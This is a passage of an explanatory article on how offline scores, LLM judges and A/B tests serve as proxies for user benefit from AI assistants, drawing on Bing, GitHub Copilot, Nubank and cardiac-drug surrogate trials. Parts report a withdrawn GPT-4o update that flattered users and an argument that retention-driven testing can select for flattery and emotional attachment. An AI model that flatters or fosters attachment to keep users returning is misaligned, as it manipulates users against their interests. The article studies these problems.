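# How offline metrics and A/B tests predict what users get from deployed AI assistants

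## What do offline metrics and A/B tests measure, and what do users care about?

AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to a single model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Companies have to judge whether each update will make users better off before they can see its long-term effects, so they rely on two kinds of early evidence. Offline metrics are scores that a company computes on a candidate version before any user sees it. A/B tests are experiments, usually short, that randomly assign users to the current version or the changed one and compare the two groups.

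Users ultimately care about the *outcome*, such as a solved problem or better health. Offline scores and most A/B results are *proxy metrics*, which companies measure in place of the outcome because they are cheaper, faster or easier to observe. OpenAI, for example, treats its offline evaluations "as a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". Medical researchers have long used proxies too, which they call surrogate endpoints.

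### One update, from training to the months after release

Suppose a company wants its assistant to give shorter, more direct answers. This change is an *intervention*, which means any single change whose effect someone measures, such as a new model, a rewritten prompt or a different way of retrieving documents. Engineers start with a base model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. At OpenAI, the reward signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things.

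The company then scores the result offline by giving both versions the same test prompts, some from public benchmarks in mathematics or coding and others from real traffic. Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' de-identified conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled those replies for safety-relevant behaviour. The offline effect is the difference between the two versions' average scores. If the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions acceptably and the new one answers 740, the effect is 4 percentage points. Companies sometimes publish such comparisons at launch. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the new model produced 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant on a set of financial, medical and legal prompts.

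A replayed conversation stops at the new reply. Nobody reads that reply, misunderstands it or acts on it.

Paying people to grade all these answers is expensive, so companies often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) that grades answers against written criteria. The assistant runs on the same kind of model. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges have matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. But judges tend to favour text they generated themselves, and a judge can give highly repeatable scores that barely agree with those of human raters.

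Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a judge that is equally accurate on both versions of an assistant only rescales the difference between them, while a judge whose accuracy depends on the version can reverse it. Suppose 70% of the old version's answers are truly good and 68% of the new version's are. A judge that passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones will score the versions at 66.0% and 64.4%, so the new version still scores lower, but by 1.6 points instead of 2. If the new version's bad answers sound more confident and the judge passes 25% of them, its score rises to 69.2% and the worse version scores higher. Adding test questions would make these scores more precise but would not correct the bias.

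If the scores look good, and neither safety tests nor staff who chat with the candidate turn up a problem, the company runs a small A/B test. It randomly assigns each user to one of two *arms*, the treatment arm with the new version or the control arm with the old one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the usual arrangement for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in which each arm gets 10% of traffic and the company reads the results after one week. Such tests are scarce. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, also at Meta, report that a typical experiment resolves only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare. An offline score can therefore matter even when the company bases its final decision on an A/B test, because the score helps determine which candidates get tested.

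After an A/B test gives a good result, the company releases the new version to everyone. It then has no users on the old version to compare with, unless it deliberately holds some back. Over the following months, the update leads some users to build habits around it and others to leave. Some get better at writing their own emails, while others stop trying. Usage changes too, but it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the update, because by then the season has changed, competitors have released products and the company has probably shipped another update or two.

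### A worked A/B test

Many A/B tests measure *retention*, the share of users who come back within a stated period, but definitions differ. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a conversational system for data analysis, counts users only if they return exactly seven days after their first active day. In the invented example below, users count if they return at any time in the seven days after they enter the test.

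Each arm has 50,000 users. In the control arm 20,000 (40.0%) return, and in the treatment arm 20,400 (40.8%) return. The *treatment effect* is the average difference the intervention makes. Its estimate here is 0.8 percentage points, or one extra returning user for every 125 who got the new version.

Two random groups of 50,000 people would differ a little even if both had the same assistant. The standard error measures how far the difference typically strays by chance:

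√(0.400 × 0.600 / 50,000 + 0.408 × 0.592 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31 points

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here gives a range of about 0.2 to 1.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so analysts would call the result statistically significant. With only 5,000 users per arm and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −1.1 to 2.7 points, and the company could not tell whether the change was a gain or a loss.

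The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if analysts computed such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of them on average would contain the true effect. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between 0.2 and 1.4. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this sort even among people with advanced statistical training. A statistically significant effect also isn't necessarily important, because in a large enough test even a trivial effect will be significant. Whether 0.8 points is a large effect depends partly on the number of users. For an assistant with a billion weekly users, OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, it would be 8 million people.

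The test shows that the new version caused more users to return within a week, because users were assigned at random and the two groups differed beforehand only by chance. In *Sports Agent*, seven-day retention rose to 2.39 times its earlier level between July and October, but users were not randomly assigned, and interest in sport changes over those months regardless of the software.

The test does not establish that anyone was better off. Some of the 20,400 people came back because the first answer helped, and others because it failed and they had to ask again. The effect is also an average, so with a net gain of 400, the new version could have brought back 900 people and kept 500 others from returning.

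### The three inferences in a launch decision

A company that launches an assistant based on offline scores and a short A/B test, believing that users will benefit, assumes three things: that the offline scores predict the A/B result, that the A/B result predicts the long-run result, and that users' behaviour shows whether they benefit. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true. For a person who types "I keep waking up at 3 a.m., what should I do?", the benefit would be a full night's sleep.

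A new version of an assistant might answer a question about sleep with fifteen well-sourced recommendations where the old one gave three. An LLM judge might score the longer answer higher, even if tired people reading on a phone gave up halfway, fewer of them returned than in the control arm, and they slept worse than they would have with the short list, both that week and six months later. An A/B test would have caught the problem that the offline score missed. Nie and colleagues report a similar case at Meta. The twelfth version of its chat model won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on user traffic, as graded by a model trained to predict human preferences, but the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9% in the A/B test.

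Another version offers a guided breathing exercise. The judge rates it highly, people come back for it, and they sleep better for a week or two. Then the exercise stops helping, and visits and sleep both return to their old level. The offline score and the A/B result agreed, and visits rose and fell with sleep, but the one-week test was too short to show the decline. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a similar decline in mood benefits. Users felt about 2.5 percentage points better in the moment with a relationship-seeking AI than with a relationship-avoiding one, but the benefit wore off over repeated sessions.

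Behavioural measurements can be accurate and stable for months while users are worse off. For example, a version that is good company at 3 a.m. could score well offline and raise retention both in the first week and six months later, while keeping its users awake chatting for an extra hour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more or may hope the host will take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from the eating. They argue that a platform can make this mistake even if its only goal is to make users happy, and that detailed A/B tests of behaviour cannot by themselves establish what users want. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes this kind of inference from behaviour, saying that the company tracks whether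 people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

### Kinds of outcome, and why companies seldom measure them

Task completion is the easiest user outcome to observe, but it usually happens outside the chat. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support assistant, a judge can check within seconds whether a reply resolves the ticket correctly. The desired outcome is that the problem stays solved, with no hand-off to a human and no new contact within seven days. A support desk can observe this because dissatisfied customers contact it again. The company behind a general assistant rarely learns the outcome, such as whether a user who asked for help with a landlord got their deposit back.

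To measure what users retain, a researcher has to take the assistant away, wait, and test them. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that usage logs cannot replace such a test because they record tasks and outputs, not what the user can later do alone. In one 120-participant trial that Fan reviews, people who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than those who had studied in the traditional way. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised test scores and that a smaller gain remained a week later. The students' own assessment of what they knew did not improve, so asking them would not have revealed the gain.

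Health changes slowly and depends on many things besides the assistant. The nutrition-chatbot trial in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) ran for seven weeks, and use of the chatbot declined in every group over that time. A longer trial gives health more time to change, but participants may have largely stopped using the assistant by then.

Measuring well-being requires questionnaires, a comparison group and people willing to answer twice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about hobbies. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and about 95% answered again two to three weeks later. About 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being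 was no better than the hobby group's. More participants drop out when the follow-up is later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Because people who drop out may differ from those who stay, the researchers had to correct statistically for the missing people.

The hardest outcome to measure is whether users still endorse their choices on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that people may regret what satisfied them in the moment and come to approve of what felt burdensome. The answer therefore depends on when someone asks, and there is no neutral rule for choosing the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it was leading users to act against their own values. The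 study could mostly measure only the potential for this, because transcripts often do not show what users value or what they did next. Occasionally users did report back, and some wrote "it wasn't me" after sending personal messages that Claude had drafted.

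## How do companies choose launch metrics for chat assistants?

An A/B test of an assistant produces many metrics, and they seldom all move the same way. For example, more users may return while fewer rate the answers highly. The company therefore has to choose its *launch metrics*, the ones that will count towards the decision to release. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a book by experimenters from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, recommend combining them into a single *overall evaluation criterion*. The criterion must be measurable within the length of an experiment, and the team must believe that raising it causes progress towards long-term goals. The first requirement is easy to check, but companies differ widely in what they have published to support the second.

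### Speed, sensitivity and direction

Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a guide based on hundreds of thousands of A/B tests, rejects the proportion of monthly active users as a test metric because a test would have to run for months to measure it. It recommends proxies that can be measured sooner, such as days active per user.

A launch metric must also be *sensitive*, meaning that a test is likely to reveal a real effect on it. Microsoft splits that probability into two factors:

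P(detecting an effect) = P(the change really affects the metric) × P(the test picks up the effect, if there is one)

The second factor, statistical power, rises with the number of users and falls when the metric varies a lot from one user to the next. With *n* users in each arm, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of about

4 × CV / √n

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. In the earlier retention example, 40% of 50,000 control users returned, so CV is √(0.4 × 0.6) / 0.4 ≈ 1.22 and the detectable change is about 2.2%, or 0.9 percentage points. A test of that size would miss a true effect of 0.8 points roughly a quarter of the time. Teams can gain power without adding users if they trim extreme values. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, cite a case in which capping revenue at $10 per user made it possible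 to detect changes 30% smaller.

Adding more users to a test helps little when very few changes truly affect the metric. If only 2 of every 100 changes do, 100 tests at 80% power will detect an average of 1.6 real effects. The usual 5% error rate will produce about 4.9 false alarms among the other 98, so about three out of four significant results will be wrong.

*Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*, Shi's 2016 talk on work with Alex Deng, names directionality and sensitivity as the two fundamental qualities of an overall evaluation criterion. A metric has a clear direction if a rise always means the same thing for the product's goals. Minutes spent with an assistant have no clear direction, because a user who stays longer may be absorbed or stuck.

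When a company combines several metrics into one score, the weights determine how much of one metric it will give up for another. For example, a company might award 1 point for each percentage-point rise in tasks solved and 3 for each percentage-point rise in retention. A version that lowers tasks solved by 2 percentage points but raises retention by 1 would score −2 + 3 = +1, so the company would launch it. The company can prevent this trade by making task success a *guardrail metric*, which must not worsen by more than a set amount, whatever else improves. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the company would reject this version.

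Guardrails need large tests too. With 5,000 users per arm, the interval in the earlier example ran from −1.1 to 2.7 points. A company that blocked only statistically significant losses would release that version, even though the true effect could be a loss of a full point.

### The Bing bug

In a well-known case from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, launch metrics improved when search results got worse. The 2012 conference paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, reports that Bing's executives had two top long-term goals, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. When a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

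People typed more queries because their first ones had failed, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more relevant compared with the search results around them. The researchers point out that relying on short-term changes in these numbers would have meant deliberately making Bing's search results worse.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three terms:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

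A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The first term, the number of users, is useless in an A/B test because the experiment's design fixes it for each arm. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous because good results should lower it by helping people find what they want sooner, but it also falls when people give up. The team therefore made the remaining term, sessions per user, a key component of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

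The total number of queries can mislead. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If a bug forces them to make 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. If they later cut back to 8 sessions, it falls to 17,600, but the test may be over by then. Linden (2012), commenting on the Bing paper, recalls a similar delay at Amazon. Pop-up advertisements did well in A/B tests, and Amazon kept them for months until it could show that they reduced both customers' happiness and revenue.

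A rise in revenue can also be good news. Kohavi, Tang and Xu open their book with a Bing employee's suggestion to lengthen ad headlines, which sat in a backlog for more than six months before a developer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and user-experience metrics, which include sessions per user, did not significantly worsen. The bug raised revenue by more than the longer headlines did, so a comparison based only on revenue would have favored the bug.

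### Checking a metric against past experiments

An increase in sessions per user is plausibly good, but the metric has poor sensitivity. Kohavi and colleagues found that running the test for longer doesn't fix this. A longer test includes more users, but the differences between heavy and light users also grow. Over 31 days, the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of the number of users changed by less than 10%. To detect smaller effects, Bing had to put more users per day into the test.

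Dmitriev and Wu describe how Bing went on to compare metrics with evidence. The team collected more than 100 past experiments, including some with known bugs. For each one, the experiment's owner and a panel of analysts judged whether the change had been good or bad for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. The team could then score any candidate metric:

label agreement = experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label / all labelled experiments

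Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user scored lowest because it hardly ever moved. They reason that if people's need for web search is constant, people will start more sessions on Bing only by leaving another search engine, and few do so during a short test. The click rate on web results scored highest. Queries per user agreed with the labels better when the team treated an increase as bad, so the lesson from the bug held across many experiments.

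The team also used the method to improve a Bing metric, the time until a user's first click on a result. It tried counting only "long" clicks, after which the user stayed away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Agreement with the labels tripled, disagreement did not increase, and sensitivity nearly doubled. In the two experiments where both versions of the metric moved significantly but in opposite directions, the long-click version was right.

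This is real validation evidence, but it depends on labels that record the informed judgement of Microsoft staff. Nobody followed the users for a year to check whether that judgement was correct. Dmitriev and Wu acknowledge that the choice of experiments was biased, and they keep the definitions of Bing's best metrics secret.

An easier check is whether users with high values of a metric also stay longer, but it can be badly misleading. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users see more errors and also have more reason to keep paying. The mistake of inferring that raising a metric would improve retention is harder to notice when the metric is, say, conversations per week rather than crashes.

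The problem is harder for chat assistants because they have no equivalent of the long click. Dmitriev and Wu discuss searches such as "time in Rome Italy", where people read the answer on the results page and leave without clicking. Many people who get what they need from an assistant also leave without clicking, as do people who give up. The number of messages in a conversation is as ambiguous as the number of queries in a session. Companies are left with ratings, return visits and estimates of whether the assistant finished the task.

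### What OpenAI says it measures

In May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI listed four kinds of check that a new model goes through:

- Offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with the model to catch problems that the automated scores and A/B tests might miss.
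- Safety evaluations can block a launch. They focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and also covered answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Small A/B tests collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Only the safety evaluations worked as guardrails. OpenAI had tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It gave no formula for weighing the other evidence. The company then promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence was staff impressions and the A/B results looked good. In effect, this made human judgement a guardrail, which is somewhat less precise than a metric but covers behaviour the company had no metric for.

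Three months later OpenAI said that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly and monthly, but that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It added that a shorter visit is often a good sign. This approach rules out the worst candidate metrics, since time spent has the same flaw as Bing's queries. But OpenAI does not explain how it determines whether users have done what they came for, or give evidence that those who did are the ones who return.

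Nick Turley, who leads the ChatGPT product, was more specific in March 2026, according to a transcript of BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). He said that OpenAI looks at many metrics, including weekly active users, and that no single one is enough to optimise for. But when the interviewer asked him to divide 100 points among them, he put all of them on long-term retention. In his view, people "coming back in three months" means that the product is really solving their problems. He gave the release of a GPT-4 model to free users as an example of a good decision, because it increased both retention and revenue. The example connects retention to revenue, but it doesn't show whether users' problems were solved.

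A one-week A/B test also cannot measure whether users return after three months. Unless a company keeps some users on the old version for a whole quarter, it needs a faster metric to stand in for three-month retention. It then has to check that the faster metric predicts retention and that retention reflects whether users' problems get solved.

For business customers, OpenAI recommends something closer to an outcome. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argues that companies should stop judging AI by seats purchased and active users, and judge it by "work accomplished". A customer picks one workflow and defines when a job is done, for example when a support issue is resolved or a code change passes its tests. The customer then sorts results into those that are ready to use, those that need correction and those that a person has to finish,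 and calculates

cost per successful task = full cost of the work / number of tasks that met the quality bar

The full cost includes staff time for reviewing and redoing work, so a model with lower fees can cost more per success. Suppose one model handles 1,000 tickets for $50 in fees and $1,000 in staff time, and 700 meet the quality standard. Each success costs $1.50. If a second model has $200 in fees, requires $520 of staff time and succeeds on 900 tickets, each success costs $0.80.

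Friar offers this measure as advice on buying AI and does not present it as a test that OpenAI's own updates must pass. The article contains no study of whether firms that score well on it are better off. The measure also works only if the customer can define "done" and observe it.

### Support desks and code editors

Customer-support companies can at least partly observe whether a job is done. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes two metrics at Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users. The first is the transactional net promoter score, a measure of satisfaction based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service when surveyed right after a support interaction. The standard calculation is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. The second is the self-service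 rate, the share of support needs that the company resolves without passing the customer to a human.

Raising an assistant's self-service rate can lower its average customer score. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers have easy problems and would give the assistant a score of 70, while the other 300 have hard problems and would give it 10. If the assistant handles everyone, its self-service rate is 100% and its average score is 52. If it immediately sends the hard cases to staff, the self-service rate falls to 70% and the average score rises to 70, although the assistant's answers are no better. Gupta and colleagues warn of this trade-off, which makes either number unsafe as the sole launch metric.

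A company that reports both metrics can still miss problems that were never solved. A customer may be pleased with a confident answer, then discover three days later that the replacement card never left the warehouse. Schultzberg's criterion of no new contact within seven days would catch that case. As validation evidence, Nubank published a correlation between its offline scores and these two metrics, but that does not establish that satisfied customers' problems stayed solved.

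Makers of coding assistants can track the assistant's output for longer, because the user works on it in the same editor. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, the share of suggested completions that developers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on this rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company therefore also began optimising for accepted and retained characters, meaning suggested text that stays in the developer's code.

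Acceptance rate and the number of characters retained can rank the same two models differently. If one model offers 100 completions of 10 characters each and developers accept 40, its acceptance rate is 40% and it contributes 400 characters. If another offers 100 completions of 60 characters each and developers accept 25 but later delete a fifth of the accepted text, its acceptance rate is 25% and 1,200 characters remain.

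Before release, GitHub runs suggested code against unit tests, has an LLM judge grade it for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and asks developers inside the company to try it in their work. It then runs an A/B test and ships only if the improvements are statistically significant. One new model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub changed metrics because of feedback from developers, which is some evidence that the old metric was wrong. But GitHub reports no comparison between retained characters and a later outcome, such as fewer bugs or projects finished sooner. Developers may keep mediocre code because it works well enough, and a long solution scores higher than an equally good short one when the metric counts characters.

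GitHub published A/B results for three releases of a related feature, which predicts a developer's next edit. Each test compared the new release with the version then in use. The last column below is calculated from GitHub's figures, assuming that they are relative changes and that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
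|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The acceptance rate improved most in November, but developers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. This could still be an improvement, because some developers had complained about too many suggestions before the May release, and the newer models interrupted them less often for nearly the same amount of accepted help. But others had asked for an assistant that jumps in immediately, and GitHub concluded that there is no universal preference. GitHub can't tell from an acceptance rate how many interruptions a useful suggestion is worth. It tested nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025 before one beat the May model, so its choice of metrics determined whether a lot of work was used.

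According to GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026), companies that buy Copilot get dashboards that count the lines of code the assistant suggested, added or deleted. GitHub describes these counts as a directional measure of output. A manager deciding whether to extend Copilot to more teams therefore mostly sees data on code volume.

### What a return visit shows

General assistants have no retained text to count, which helps explain why OpenAI gives return visits so much weight. Return visits are a good metric because returning takes time, so users are less likely to do it by accident than to click, and a person who got a bad answer can go to a competitor. Bad experiences also seem to have lasting effects. Kohavi and colleagues found that three months after a bug gave Bing users very poor service, the affected groups had still not fully recovered to their earlier levels.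 Measuring return visits over a long period also filters out some false signals, since someone who comes back the next morning because yesterday's answer failed will probably not still be doing so in three months.

But the case for using sessions as a metric is weaker for assistants than for search. Dmitriev and Wu could interpret additional sessions as a gain over a rival because they assumed that people's need for search was constant. An assistant can create some of its own demand, for example by ending each answer with an offer to continue or by becoming what a person usually turns to for company at night. Visits will then rise even though no competitor has lost a user and the assistant has solved no additional problems.

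Return visits also reflect both how useful an assistant is and how hard it is to leave. Turley credits personalisation with a material effect on how people come back to ChatGPT, since the product learns about its users over time. Remembering a user's circumstances raises retention both by improving the answers and by making it harder to switch, because the user would have to explain those circumstances again to a new assistant.

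*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeated testing can push an assistant towards retaining users even if no engineer intends it. Each update changes many small habits of the model. A company that keeps the updates after which more users return also keeps the habits that brought them back, which may include flattery or encouraging emotional attachment as well as better answers. The post bases its argument on how selection works, and it proposes measuring whether models try to retain users by means other than helping them. The strength of the effect depends on how much weight companies give to retention, and OpenAI has not published the weight it uses.

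OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the number. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record daily and weekly active users as a sign of growth and describes advertising as part of the business. Even a company that sincerely believes return visits reflect usefulness may have little reason to look hard for cases where they don't.

Microsoft's guide calls days active and sessions per user "poor indicators of success" in a mature product but good guardrails, because they are hard to raise in a short test and can fall easily. A team applying this to an assistant would hold a launch if return visits fell, until someone had explained the drop, and would not count a rise as success without separate evidence that users got what they came for. Return visits can also fall because the assistant has improved, for example if it sorts out a person's tax return in one visit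 instead of four.

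## What does medicine require before one measurement may replace another?

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, and a trial partly stopped in 1989 showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would also prevent deaths.

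The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this hope in heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried the study drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a heart recording. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only these patients, who had all responded well on the surrogate, were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo in the main experiment.

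The researchers withdrew encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them were dying. Their final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
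| Total | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, the problem doctors had prescribed the drugs to control.

Other measurements would not have given a warning either, because fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in both groups. The researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people. They went on testing a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of the project, reports that they stopped that study early too, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

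### Prentice's criteria

In the same year as the first results, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if testing whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid way to test whether it affects the outcome. Under this definition, a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate must also have no effect on the outcome.

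Write Z for the treatment a person gets, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, express Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

- P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y): the treatment affects the outcome.
- P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y): the surrogate carries information about the outcome.
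- P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S): among people with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The central requirement is that the outcome be independent of treatment given the surrogate, which is *unit-level surrogacy*. To see why it matters, split the chance of a good outcome according to the surrogate:

P(Y | Z) = sum over all values s of P(Y | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If independence holds, the first factor is the same in both arms, so the treatment can change the outcome only by changing how many people have each surrogate value. For a chat assistant with thumbs-up ratings as the surrogate, independence would mean that people who give a thumbs-up solve their problems equally often whichever version they used, and that the same is true of people who don't.

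Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Researchers could judge anti-smoking lessons by how much people smoke afterwards, but they could not use that measure to judge a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

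Even within one kind of treatment, the requirement is hard to meet. Prentice discusses trials of breast-cancer screening in which researchers would count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry very little risk of death. It must also be strict enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of death after an advanced diagnosis. Broadening the definition makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder.

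There is also a gap in the criteria when a surrogate has more than two values. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a data set to show it. Here are their proportions, recast as ratings of an assistant:

| Rating | Control users | Treatment users | Share who solve their problem, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Fair | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Good | 30% | 50% | 80% |

The outcome depends only on the rating, and the treatment changes the ratings, yet 56% of users solve their problem in each arm. A team that counted only good ratings would see a gain of 20 percentage points even though no more users had solved their problem. Prentice ruled out such exact cancellations by assumption. He expected the assumption to be harmless in most cases but wanted researchers to justify it.

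### Why correlation is not enough

Correlation with the outcome satisfies only the condition that S carries information about Y, though people often cite it to defend a surrogate. In people with AIDS, a falling count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, repeatedly predicted earlier death, but Buyse and Molenberghs report that the count was of limited value as a surrogate. Although doctors could use it to follow a patient's illness, a drug's effect on the count did not reliably show whether patients would live longer.

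Ratings of an assistant could correlate with solved problems in the same way, because people with easy questions tend to get them solved and to be pleased. The correlation would exist even if a new version raised ratings only by being more charming.

The obvious way to check independence is to compare outcomes in the two arms among people with the same surrogate value and see whether they still differ. Buyse and Molenberghs tried this with a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The drug did harm. After a year, 54% of patients on it had lost at least three lines, against 38% on placebo. The odds of this loss, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it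 doesn't, were 1.93 times as high with the drug.

After adjustment for sight at six months, this ratio fell to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant, so the surrogate passed the usual test. But a trial may have too few patients to detect a remaining difference, which makes this test easiest to pass when the evidence is weakest.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin had suggested in 1992 that researchers instead estimate the *proportion explained*, the share of the treatment effect that the surrogate accounts for:

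proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate / total effect)

In the eye trial, the estimated share of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains is 1 − 0.36/0.66 ≈ 0.45, where 0.36 and 0.66 are logarithms of odds ratios. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 4.35, so the surrogate might explain none of the effect or more than 400% of it.

The number is so unstable because its denominator, the effect on the outcome, is uncertain, and dividing by something that may be close to zero can give almost any value. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 0.22 and 0.75. Researchers can get a usable estimate only if they have measured the effect on the outcome very precisely, and then they hardly need a surrogate for that treatment. The quantity is also not a true proportion, because it rises above 1 whenever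 the adjustment reverses the direction of the effect.

Buyse and Molenberghs recommend two other quantities. One is the association between surrogate and outcome among people who received the same treatment. It was strong in the eye trial, where patients who lost two lines by six months had about 18.5 times the odds of losing three by a year (interval 8.9 to 38.8). The other is the *relative effect*, the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. This was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. Sight at six months therefore predicted well how an individual patient would do, but the trial could not establish how large a drug's effect would be at a year, given its effect at six months.

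### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose a company tests a new version of an assistant, using thumbs-up ratings as the surrogate and solved problems as the outcome:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give a thumbs-up | 50% | 70% |
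| Of those, share who solve their problem | 80% | 60% |
| Share of other users who solve it | 40% | 30% |
| All users who solve it | 60% | 51% |

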